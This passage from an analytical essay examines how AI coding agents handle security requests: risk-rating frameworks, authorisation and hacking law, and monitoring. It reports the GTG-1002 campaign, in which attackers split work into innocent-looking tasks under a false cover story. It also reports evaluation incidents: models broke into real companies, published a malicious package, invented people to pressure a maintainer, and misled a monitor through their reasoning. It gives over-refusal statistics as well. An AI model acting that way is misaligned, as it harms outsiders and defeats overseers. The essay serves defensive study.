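| Looser rule | Allow | Allow | Probably refuse |

The known samples give an attacker nothing new, but the risk is low rather than negligible because real malware could escape from the test. The test file alone would carry negligible risk. *Issues Involved in the "Creation" of Samples for Testing* (2016), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, warns that preventing an escape takes particular care when a security product needs an internet connection to work.

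The harness gets a medium risk rating because it could help a spammer who pointed it at a similar filter. It could also help the company retrain its classifier against many kinds of unwanted message. If it only replayed messages that the company had already labelled, its contribution and risk would both fall.

The undetected program gets a high risk rating because the product it evades also protects many other customers, and its whole purpose is to go unnoticed. The paper's example of expert-level work is a similar request, for a simulated attack that tests an endpoint product by evading it.

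The defensive benefit of (c) is the most debatable rating in the table. Anti-malware testers have argued for decades about whether to write new malware for tests, and AMTSO's document, adopted in 2009, presents both sides without endorsing either. Supporters say the surest way to test a vendor's claim that its product stops previously unseen threats is to write one. Opponents answer that real malware is plentiful (testers were finding over 45,000 unique samples a day in 2009) and that invented samples may not resemble what attackers do. They would rather stop updating a product on one date and test it on malware that appeared later. Supporters reply that this doesn't work for products that depend on the cloud. Both sides accept that a sample using a previously unknown technique could guide malware authors and should never become public.

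A moderate rating seems about right for most testers, since they could answer much of their question with fresh samples of real malware. That rating may be too low for a red team whose client faces skilled intruders.

The strict rule in Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* allows a request only if it has low Offensive Risk and at least moderate Defensive Benefit. As worded, it allows (a) and refuses the other two. (One entry in the paper's appendix conflicts with this wording, because it marks a request with low risk and moderate benefit as refused.) The paper acknowledges that such a policy would probably block many legitimate defensive requests, and (b) looks like one of them. The rule refuses the harness because of its medium risk rating, however much it might help the company.

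The paper's looser rules use all five dimensions. The loosest would allow (b), whose exact combination of ratings appears among the published outcomes. It should also allow (a), since it accepts a slightly worse combination. The published outcomes don't include (c)'s exact combination. The closest match differs only in having negligible benefit, and all three sample policies refuse it.

The answer for (c) therefore depends mostly on whether its risk is high or medium. Someone could argue for medium, because the program evades a single product and the vendor can update it. The loosest rule would then probably allow the request, while the middle one would probably forbid it. A developer considering the loosest rule should also consider what else it allows. One of the paper's examples is a request to stop a network monitor from raising alerts about traffic from certain addresses, so that data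 can leave outside business hours. Administrators do make exceptions like this, but someone stealing data would want the same change. The loosest rule allows the request, and the other two forbid it.

Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three. Their ratings can help two people identify exactly what they disagree about, which a label such as "dual use" does not. The developer still has to decide how much risk to accept.

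### When experts disagree

It matters whether experts would choose the same step on the risk scale if a difference of one step can change the answer. Linder and colleagues saw only minor disagreement about Offensive Action Contribution. Their experts disagreed about whether one credential-theft task needed an apprentice or a practitioner. The paper calls ratings of Expected Frequency highly subjective because experts rely on what they have seen in their own jobs. It gives no overall figure for agreement.

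Their reply is to have several experts rate each request and combine the results. They would also use available data, such as incident reports and statistics from security forums, and they think frequency ratings should probably come from data rather than opinion. Since nobody can rate every request by hand, a developer would need to train a classifier on the experts' ratings.

Combining ratings helps when the errors are random, but it helps less when the raters share a background. A panel of professional penetration testers might all think that evasion tests are more common than they are, and a classifier trained on their ratings would learn the same mistake. Data on legitimate requests would help, but even perfect data would not show how often attackers ask for the same thing. Linder and colleagues suggest adding the frequency of attackers' requests as a sixth dimension, since the ratio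 of legitimate to malicious requests may matter more than either number, and for evasion tools it probably does.

Guru and colleagues provide some evidence that what people ask AI to do helps predict how dangerous they are. The 54 banned accounts that had used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. No other technique was as strong a marker of a high-risk actor. However, some of the difference may come from the scoring method, because the score includes how much the model contributed and what impact it had.

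An attacker's skill correlates only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is another reason not to assume that a simple request is safe, although Technical Complexity describes the answer, not the person asking.

Guru and colleagues also expect a request's content to become less informative as more attackers ask for the same things. The group behind the November 2025 campaign received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but stood out because of how it combined them.

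### Tasks split into innocent-looking parts

That group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic, each job appeared legitimate on its own. This is a serious problem for the content view. If each part contributes little and carries little risk, a rule that rates one request at a time will allow all of them, and the attacker can then combine the results.

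Linder and colleagues offer two replies to this case. One is to rate each request by the most serious attack it could reasonably support. That would catch some parts, but much routine work could also support a serious attack, including listing the machines on a network or checking that a password works. Applying this rule firmly would bring back much of the over-refusal that the framework is supposed to reduce.

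Their other, more convincing reply is that rating single requests is "necessary but not sufficient", and that developers also need controls that work across requests. An agent that sees the whole session can notice when a product check has gradually turned into a search for an undetectable program, but not if the attacker spreads the work over many accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a defence for that situation, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They first showed that a standard monitor, which scores one conversation at a time, caught attacks spread across accounts only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. Their own monitor also scores each conversation for suspicion, but then groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads the related conversations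 together and judges whether they belong to one attack.

In simulated traffic, grouping conversations by similarity caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitoring and added almost no delay to around 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse them across accounts. However, its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations mixed in 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a commercial service presumably has far more than that. The method could also flag a class of students doing the same security exercise. Developers also can't group conversations that an attacker has had with another company's model.

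Monitoring across accounts therefore seems worth having, but it complicates the content view because the same harmless-looking request may get different answers depending on what other people have recently asked.

### When the same content deserves different answers

A vendor's engineer and a criminal can send request (c) in identical words. Both requests would get the same ratings, so a rule based on those ratings must either refuse the engineer or help the criminal. Better raters wouldn't solve this, because nothing in the request distinguishes the two people. Lukošiūtė and Swanda similarly found their neutral questions hard to classify as malicious without knowing more about who was asking. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) go further in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* and argue that an agent should examine the target itself before deciding.

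Linder and colleagues accept much of this. They propose different rules for different levels of verification, so that an agent could give a trusted professional help that it would refuse an anonymous user. They also point out that an agent can answer in part, and that a developer might let it write code but not run it. Anthropic already does some of this in its verification programme, which has separate tiers for defensive work and red teams.

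Under this arrangement, the ratings mostly determine how much the agent needs to know about the user. Anyone should be able to get help with (a). For (b), some evidence that the classifier belongs to the user's company would make the decision much easier. For (c), the ratings are a good reason to refuse a stranger, but the vendor's engineer will need another way to get help.

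## Authorisation and what a claim of permission is worth

Unlike a criminal, a security vendor's engineer who wants an undetected program has permission. Professional testers need permission because much of what they do on a client's network would otherwise be a crime, and they document it in a fairly standard way. A coding agent usually gets only a sentence from the user claiming permission, perhaps with a document that the agent can't check.

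### How penetration testers get permission

Before a penetration test starts, someone with authority over the systems normally signs a written agreement. A company's head of IT can approve an attack on the company's own servers, but probably not on a payroll service that the company rents from another firm. Testers don't have permission to attack a system if the wrong person signed for it, even if they sincerely believe they do.

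The agreement defines the scope, typically by listing the network addresses, applications or buildings to test and anything the client wants left alone. A hospital might exclude every device connected to a patient. The rules of engagement state which methods the testers may use and when. The rules might allow fake emails to staff but forbid anything that could crash a server.

The testers also get a contact they can call at any hour if something breaks. The client's security staff need the same contact so that, if they find an intruder, they can check whether their own company hired them. The permission has an end date, and a tester who carries on after it is an intruder.

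These arrangements work because people can check them with each other. An agent with an email tool could write to the named contact, but the user would supply the address and could have just created it.

An agent can also be wrong about what it has permission to do when nobody has lied to it. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) describes a January 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the open internet. The model broke into a third party's system, gained administrator access and read personal information, apparently treating all of this as part of the test. Anthropic's authority over the test did not extend to that system. A list of permitted addresses, enforced by the network, would probably have prevented the break-in.

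### What a client can't agree to

Permission to test a network is weaker evidence than it seems when the request is for a tool that defeats someone else's product. Suppose a client signs an agreement that covers its laptops and the endpoint product installed on them. The client can agree to have the product evaded on those laptops, but it can't agree on behalf of the vendor or the vendor's other customers, and the same tool may also work on those customers' machines.

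A careful agreement can deal with some of this by covering the tool as well as the test, including where the tool may run, who keeps a copy, when the testers must delete it and whether the vendor gets a report. An agent could also write the tool so that it runs only on the client's machines, although a user with the source code could remove that restriction. The vendor's engineer is in a better position than the client's tester, because the vendor can approve the work and fix the gap for everyone.

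Owning the test machines is very weak evidence that an operator will use an exploit only with permission. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude for sustained research against a major security product. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and confirmed them in their own lab. In the same effort, they developed working exploits for several families of network and security appliances, then tried to exploit those appliances at government organisations in several countries. If an agent had asked, the operators could truthfully have said that they owned the lab.

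### Where intent makes a tool criminal

The main federal hacking law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers access to computers without authorisation. Under the charging policy in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the US Department of Justice's manual, prosecutors will not charge someone with unauthorised access if anyone "with the authority to grant such authorization" had allowed it, or if the defendant did not know the facts that made it unauthorised. Writing an evasion tool on one's own machine would not normally be enough for those charges, because they require unauthorised access to a computer, though other charges might apply to someone who gave the tool to a criminal.

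The policy also tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the findings mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. The department last updated the policy in May 2022. The policy gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and it does not affect civil claims under the Act, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*.

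Models can refuse to carry out an attack even when there would be no unauthorised access to prosecute. Jones and colleagues put their own dummy web pages behind real organisations' addresses and asked agents to attack them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, citing the Act and the address, although the servers belonged to the researchers.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 (*Computer misuse offences*) makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a program intending that someone use it for a computer misuse offence. It is also a crime to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years. The official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which created these offences, describe obtaining a tool as an offence when the person means to supply it to others, but the current text also covers people who obtain one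 to use themselves.

A tester who writes an evasion tool for a client's authorised test therefore commits no offence under section 3A by writing it, while someone who writes an identical file to commit a crime does. The law is more demanding when the author shares the tool. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, advises them to consider what the tool does and how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it. Sending it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals suggests more thought than posting it openly. Possession alone is not an offence, and prosecutors must prove that the suspect believed the tool was likely to be misused, not merely suspected that it might be.

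An agent that writes evasion tools for any user who asks looks more like the open posting than the vetted list. The guidance doesn't mention AI services, so this comparison is not a legal conclusion, but it is a fair way to think about the developer's responsibility.

German law focuses on the program's purpose. Section 202c of the Criminal Code, in the current wording on lexmea's *§ 202c StGB*, covers anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or passing on programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence. The penalty is a fine or up to two years in prison. Security researchers have long disliked this wording, because the same program may be used to test a defence or to defeat it. An EU directive is clearer about the person's state of mind. It requires countries to punish anyone who makes such a tool "without right and with the intention that it be used" for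 an offence, as quoted in the official notes to *Section 42*, a later British amendment on obtaining hacking tools.

In May 2009, Germany's constitutional court declined to take up complaints against section 202c (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *2 BvR 2233/07*), but the dispute has continued. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's society of computer scientists, argues in its lobbying entry *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026) that the section leaves researchers having to prove that their work is legitimate, which is difficult. The carmakers' association, the Verband der Automobilindustrie, also wants more legal certainty. It points out in *Änderung von StGB §202a ff "Hackerparagraph" im Sinne der Rechtssicherheit von Penetrationstests* (2024) that other regulations require carmakers to carry out penetration tests.

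### Reforms in Germany and Britain

Germany's justice ministry published a draft reform in November 2024 that was meant to draw a clear legal line between acceptable security research and conduct that deserves punishment (BMJ, 2024). But Kipker notes in *The new cybercriminal law* that the draft would amend only the sections on spying on data, intercepting it and altering it, so section 202c, which covers tools, would stay as it is. The current governing parties promised "legal certainty for IT security research" in their coalition agreement. According to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*, the ministry has yet to deliver it, and the head of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, has called for researchers to be free from prosecution. The computer scientists were still asking for a reform in August 2026.

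The British government promised in December 2025 to create a legal defence for researchers, and in May 2026 it announced plans to amend the Computer Misuse Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that people briefed on the plans described a very narrow defence. It would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, currently about 300 people in an industry of nearly 70,000. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

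As described, this defence would not protect someone who makes an evasion tool. It might not protect an accredited researcher who uses a coding agent to scan either, because the researcher would have to carry out the test personally, and the plans did not address whether an agent's work would count.

Courts can decide these cases on intent because they judge them afterwards, when a prosecutor may have evidence from the defendant's messages, payments and victims. An agent has to decide before any of that evidence exists, often with only the user's account of themselves to go on.

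### The false claim in the GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company made public in November 2025. Anthropic has high confidence that the group was Chinese state-sponsored, while MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the actor only as having a "likely China nexus". The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

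Anthropic's two accounts of the cover story about defensive testing differ slightly. In the full report, the operators claimed to work for security firms, while in the shorter summary they told Claude that it worked for one. Claude Code had no reliable way to check either claim.

The operators chose the targets. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords, moved further into the networks and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

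The approvals may have made the campaign look more like a real penetration test, where testers often check with the client before a risky step. Claude stopped and waited for human approval, but the people who gave it had no authority over the systems Claude was about to attack.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity, without first having to disprove the cover story. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. Some independent researchers later doubted that the attack's automation was as unprecedented as Anthropic had claimed, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. The cover story is just as useful an example either way, since the lie would matter even if humans had done half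 the work.

Some of Claude's actions also fitted poorly with the claim of authorised testing. A tester may copy a few records to prove that a weakness is real, but has little reason to sort a client's data by its intelligence value. An agent that compared the work with the claim would have had grounds to stop. However, the operators had split the work among many agents, and each may have seen too little to notice the mismatch.

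### What a claim does to the odds

An invented example shows how little a claim of authorisation can prove. Suppose 10,000 people ask an agent for help with security work, and 9,900 are legitimate and 100 are malicious. The odds that any one of them is legitimate are 99 to 1. Suppose also that 40% of the legitimate users and 60% of the malicious ones say they have authorisation. Attackers could plausibly say so more often, because honest users may see no need to explain themselves. Among the users who claim authorisation, the odds of being legitimate are then 66 to 1, which is lower than before.

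Suppose also that the developer offers a check, such as having an employer vouch for the user, which 50% of the legitimate users pass and 1% of the malicious ones do. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (share of legitimate users who give the signal ÷ share of malicious users who give it)

For the claim, this is 99 × (40 ÷ 60), or 66 to 1. For the check, it is 99 × (50 ÷ 1), or 4,950 to 1. The same results come from counting people:

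| Group | Legitimate | Malicious | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 9,900 | 100 | 99 to 1 |
| Claims authorisation | 3,960 | 60 | 66 to 1 |
| Makes no claim | 5,940 | 40 | 148.5 to 1 |
| Passes the check | 4,950 | 1 | 4,950 to 1 |
| Doesn't pass the check | 4,950 | 99 | 50 to 1 |

In this example, a claim of authorisation raises the probability that a user is malicious only slightly, from one in 100 to about one in 67. That increase wouldn't justify refusing people because they mention permission, even though the student defenders' requests were refused more often when they claimed authorisation. The agent would do better to give the claim almost no weight in either direction.

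Failing the check isn't strong evidence of malice either. Half the legitimate users fail it, perhaps because they are students or work alone, and they outnumber the attackers who fail by 50 to 1.

Attackers probably make up a larger share of the people who ask for evasion tools. If there are only three legitimate users for every malicious one, a claim of permission lowers the odds that a user is legitimate to 2 to 1, so a third of the people who make the claim are attackers. The check raises those odds to 150 to 1.

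The percentages would also change once people learned how the agent behaves. If it helped everyone who claimed authorisation, nearly every attacker would make the claim. If all the attackers and 40% of the legitimate users make it, the odds that a person making the claim is legitimate fall to about 40 to 1. Once the remaining legitimate users learn to make it too, the odds return to 99 to 1, and the agent learns nothing from the claim.

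Signals that are harder to fake therefore generally deserve more trust. An attacker can easily type a sentence claiming permission. A signed letter from a client is not much better if the agent can't contact the signatory, because a forger needs only a template and a few minutes. Getting a real employer to vouch for a false identity is much harder. But a requirement also has to be difficult mainly for liars. A $5,000 fee would keep out students and independent researchers, while a successful extortion gang could easily afford it.

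Even evidence of legitimacy that is hard to fake can mislead. One criminal in Anthropic's September 2026 report had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have also collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Bug bounties are rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. If the claim is true, this person had a real record as a security researcher and might have passed a check for one.

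### What a claim is still good for

An agent can use a claim of permission to limit its work even if the claim doesn't prove who the user is. If a user says that the test covers three servers and ends on Friday, the agent can refuse to touch a fourth server and stop work on Friday evening. These limits barely restrict an honest tester, since the real agreement contains them too. They also protect the tester from the agent's mistakes.

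An agent can ask for these details when the user leaves them out. Someone running a real test can say at once who owns the systems, what is out of bounds and whom to call if a server goes down. A liar can make up the answers, but then has to keep the rest of the work consistent with them. If the client is supposedly a dental practice in Leeds and the next file contains addresses belonging to a foreign ministry, the agent can see a contradiction it would otherwise have missed, and that is a good reason to stop. A consistent story still proves little, because a careful attacker will avoid such slips.

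A specific claim also leaves a record. If the claim turns out to be false, the developer has a stronger reason to close the account, and it may matter in court. The US Department of Justice tells prosecutors that a defendant's statements can help show they knew they had no permission. For example, someone who told an agent that their permission ended on Friday would find it hard to argue that they didn't know an attack the following Monday was unauthorised.

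Holding someone accountable for a false claim of permission depends on knowing who made it. Anthropic found a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys. A false claim made with a stolen key mostly causes trouble for the key's owner. Developers can reduce this problem with identity checks and better account security, but an agent can do little about it during a conversation.

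### Taking users at their word

One view is that agents should accept plausible claims at face value when the work is low-risk. Most people who ask for such help are probably honest, and demanding proof from all of them would waste a lot of time to inconvenience a few attackers, and would leave the agent of little use to professionals. In an example from Jones and colleagues, Claude Code refused to test a Wikipedia login page for someone who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer, because it couldn't verify the claim. They considered the refusal appropriate, but warned that agents that refuse all tests of live or staging systems would quickly become unusable for legitimate security work.

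The objection to this rule is that a claim of permission doesn't help the agent decide. The agent should do a task that is safe enough to do for a stranger, whether or not the user claims authorisation. When a task is acceptable only with permission, the agent has to rely on a sentence that anyone can type. Attackers can also break a serious operation into low-risk pieces, as GTG-1002 did, and give the same cover story with each one.

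A claim of permission shouldn't unlock dangerous help, but it can be useful when an ordinary request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks why a scan of an office network keeps missing some machines. If the user says they administer that network, the agent can give a more useful answer, and a false claim would do little harm because the advice is in standard manuals. The agent can reasonably take the user's word when helping would still have been acceptable if the claim turned out to be false.

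An agent can judge how far to rely on a claim of permission by asking what harm would follow if the claim were false. An administrator's request to replay known malware samples against a newly bought scanner passes this test easily. A request for a program that escapes detection fails it, because a false claim would put a working evasion tool in a criminal's hands, and a more detailed story from the user wouldn't change that. A request for a test harness for a company's own content classifier falls in between. If the user is lying about who owns the classifier, a spammer gets some help, but the agent may be able to learn more about ownership from the code and data in front of it than from the user's account.

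## Evidence an agent can gather from the target and the workspace

A coding agent asked to get messages past a content classifier usually has more evidence than a chatbot, which sees only the user's question and perhaps the reason they give for asking. The agent can open the workspace, where it may find the classifier's source code, the test settings and the network address where the messages should go. It also sees the replies to the messages it sends.

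The agent needs to look at much of this anyway, because it can't connect a test harness to a classifier without reading some code. If the folder also contains the classifier's training data, a year of commits by several people and a script that retrains the classifier on messages it missed, the user's claim that their company owns the classifier is much easier to believe than it would be in a chat window. If the folder contains only login details for dozens of accounts on another company's service, the harness is probably for sending spam.

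### What counts for and against a legitimate test

No single finding settles the matter, but some should count for much more than others.

| What the agent finds | How it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated test machine | For, because a mistake can't reach anyone else | The user can copy the finished tool elsewhere |
| The classifier's source code, training data and history of changes | Strongly for | Thieves can steal code, and anyone can download an open-source classifier |
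| A security product's unreleased detection rules | Strongly for, because the user probably works for the vendor | The user may be an intruder, or an employee acting without permission |
| An ordinary retail copy of a security product | Hardly at all | Testers and criminals can both buy one |
| A third party's live service as the only target | Against, unless the owner has agreed | Some owners invite outside testing |
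| Stolen passwords, lists of victims or ransom notes | Strongly against building anything new | Investigators hold the same material after a break-in |

Evidence against the user is generally more reliable than evidence in their favour, since few people plant signs of their own guilt. But people who investigate attacks also have incriminating files. Hugging Face's investigators had a workspace full of attack commands and malicious code, and an agent that judged them by those files would have refused to help. The agent therefore has to consider the task together with the workspace. An investigator would normally ask it to explain what a piece of malware did, but would not normally ask it to make the malware harder to detect.

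An isolated machine prevents accidents but not misuse. A criminal and a penetration tester would both have good reason to build an undetectable program on one.

### Checking the target before deciding

Jones and colleagues, from the AI security company Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, want agents to check their surroundings and base refusals on what they find. Their June 2026 framework is a response to models that decide mostly from the wording of a request and the name of the target. For example, a model will often refuse to attack a famous website's address even if that address leads to a practice copy on the user's own computer.

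They propose that an agent first examine the target, including its security certificate and the content of its pages. It would then work out what kind of system it has found, and only after that weigh the findings together with what the user says they intend. The framework divides targets into three classes:

- **Red (always refuse):** government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, where an unauthorised test could cause physical harm or widespread disruption.
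- **Green (always allow):** obviously fake targets, such as practice servers and dummy sites on the user's own machine.
- **Yellow (depends on context):** everything else, which Jones and colleagues say includes most security work.

The classes make sense for websites, the only targets the framework tries to cover, but they would work badly for evasion tools. A security product installed on a test machine looks like a green target, so an agent that looked only at the target would always allow one of the riskiest requests it could receive. The agent also has to consider what the user could do with the finished tool.

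The yellow class also doesn't settle the hardest decisions. An agent can check a target and find that it is a real company's live website, but a certificate or home page rarely shows whether the owner has agreed to a test.

### Refusing the dummy and attacking the real site

Jones and colleagues tested eight models on common web vulnerabilities, running each model five times on each of 20 tasks. Every scenario involved one of the four red sectors. In one test, the target was a bare dummy server with a real site's address, so a refusal counted as a mistake. In another, the vulnerable pages were part of realistic production sites, and the correct response was to refuse.

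| Model | Refused on the dummy server | Refused on realistic production sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 99% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B (Nvidia) | 3% | 5% or less |

Across the two tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every harmless task and attempted every task it should have refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most useful model on the dummy server, but mainly because it rarely refused.

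The surroundings may not explain the whole reversal, because the instructions apparently also differed between the tests. Even so, models that could recognise a live site from its contents should have refused far more often in the second test.

Jones and colleagues wanted models to become aware of the setting and then refuse, but this happened in only 18 of the 800 runs on realistic sites, 13 of them with GPT-5.2. That figure slightly understates how well the models did. The two OpenAI models refused 83 times in total, usually without examining the site first, and those refusals would protect a hospital just as well. But a model that refuses without examining the site will also refuse someone testing a practice copy.

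Recognising a live site did not make models stop either. In a further test, models had to plan a security assessment of unmodified public websites without attacking anything. GPT-5.1 Codex Max correctly identified the sites as real 98% of the time and never refused. Planning is less harmful than attacking, so some of this compliance was reasonable, but the models' explanations are harder to defend. When the researchers later asked why they had gone ahead, 69% of the answers mentioned a defensive purpose that nobody had given them.

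Misleading surroundings also fooled the models, all of which usually mistook real sites for test environments.

The percentages are not a reliable description of current agents, because all eight models are now several generations old and the benchmark covers only websites, while the most serious attacks often involve internal systems. But some newer models still notice that a target is real and fail to act on that knowledge, which caused real break-ins in mid-2026.

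### Claude's attacks on real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had started its review a week earlier, after learning that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and found the break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs.

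The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information, the flag. They were built by Irregular, where most of Linder and colleagues work. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that accompany its released models, as is usual when testing what a model can do.

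In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target and then found a real company with nearly the same name. In every run it recognised that the company's system was real, but it carried on. It took login credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then it persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

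The third case involved an unreleased research model whose target shut down partway through the exercise. The model searched for the target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had similar trouble, though it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released on 4 August, counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

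Faulty instructions explain part of this. In some runs, the agent wrongly believed it could solve the task only by going out of bounds, but it also went out of bounds in runs where it had everything it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports this behaviour in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, too many to dismiss as an isolated event. However, AISI could not establish when the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

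### Explaining the evidence away

Anthropic at first considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. The models had received false information about the internet, and in their reasoning they often called what they saw a simulation.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning. The models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still thought that its misleading instructions had contributed.

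In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of the original explanation in a longer investigation. It renamed the motivated reasoning "biased reasoning" and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

The investigators showed each piece of evidence from the PyPI run by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the evidence a sign of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

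That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies answered a direct question, while the original model only sometimes commented on whether its surroundings were real. The operator had also told the original that there was no internet access, and a fair-minded reader who knew that would also have thought a simulation more likely.

A second experiment is more worrying because it measured what the model did. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real more often, up from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time either way. Only a plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative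 in 22% of replays.

The model already had plenty of evidence from its surroundings and didn't act on it, so more would not have helped much here. This is a problem for any policy that relies on an agent to inspect its target and then restrain itself.

### What made the models stop

Opus 4.7 responded to statements about permission but not to evidence that its target was real. In replays of its attack, it interacted with the real company's system 69% of the time. When Anthropic added a public registration record showing an established business, the rate was 67%. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions involved reading rather than tampering. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

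This makes sense if the model already believed the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part. The model had almost never asked itself who had given permission. When the investigators asked who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. An agent should ask itself both questions before it starts.

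Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder of which systems were permitted, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. An agent on a long job therefore needs to check which systems are permitted at the start and again just before each action that could harm an outsider.

It may be better to give that check to a separate model that isn't responsible for finishing the task, and to show it the evidence as well as the agent's account of it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But the same monitor caught the unreleased research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, so at least some monitors should see the reasoning.

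Agents also need a way to give up. In the January incident, an early Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a penalty-free way to quit, that model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to state which systems are in and out of bounds, and to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the description is false, and the model may then treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

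Newer models do better, though not well enough to trust on their own. In a simulated exercise designed to provoke the same behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the exercise was fake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 nevertheless raises the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, from very low to low, citing the uncertainty these incidents created.

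If an agent can't reliably tell a simulation from the real internet, guessing correctly that a target is simulated is a poor excuse for attacking it. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this advice and reports that a belief in being tested influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not explained whether that belief made the model's behaviour better or worse. The constitution's advice seems right for an agent attacking a defensive system, because treating a practice server as real takes extra time and perhaps fails the exercise, while treating a real server as practice can harm a stranger.

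### Faked surroundings and intrusive checks

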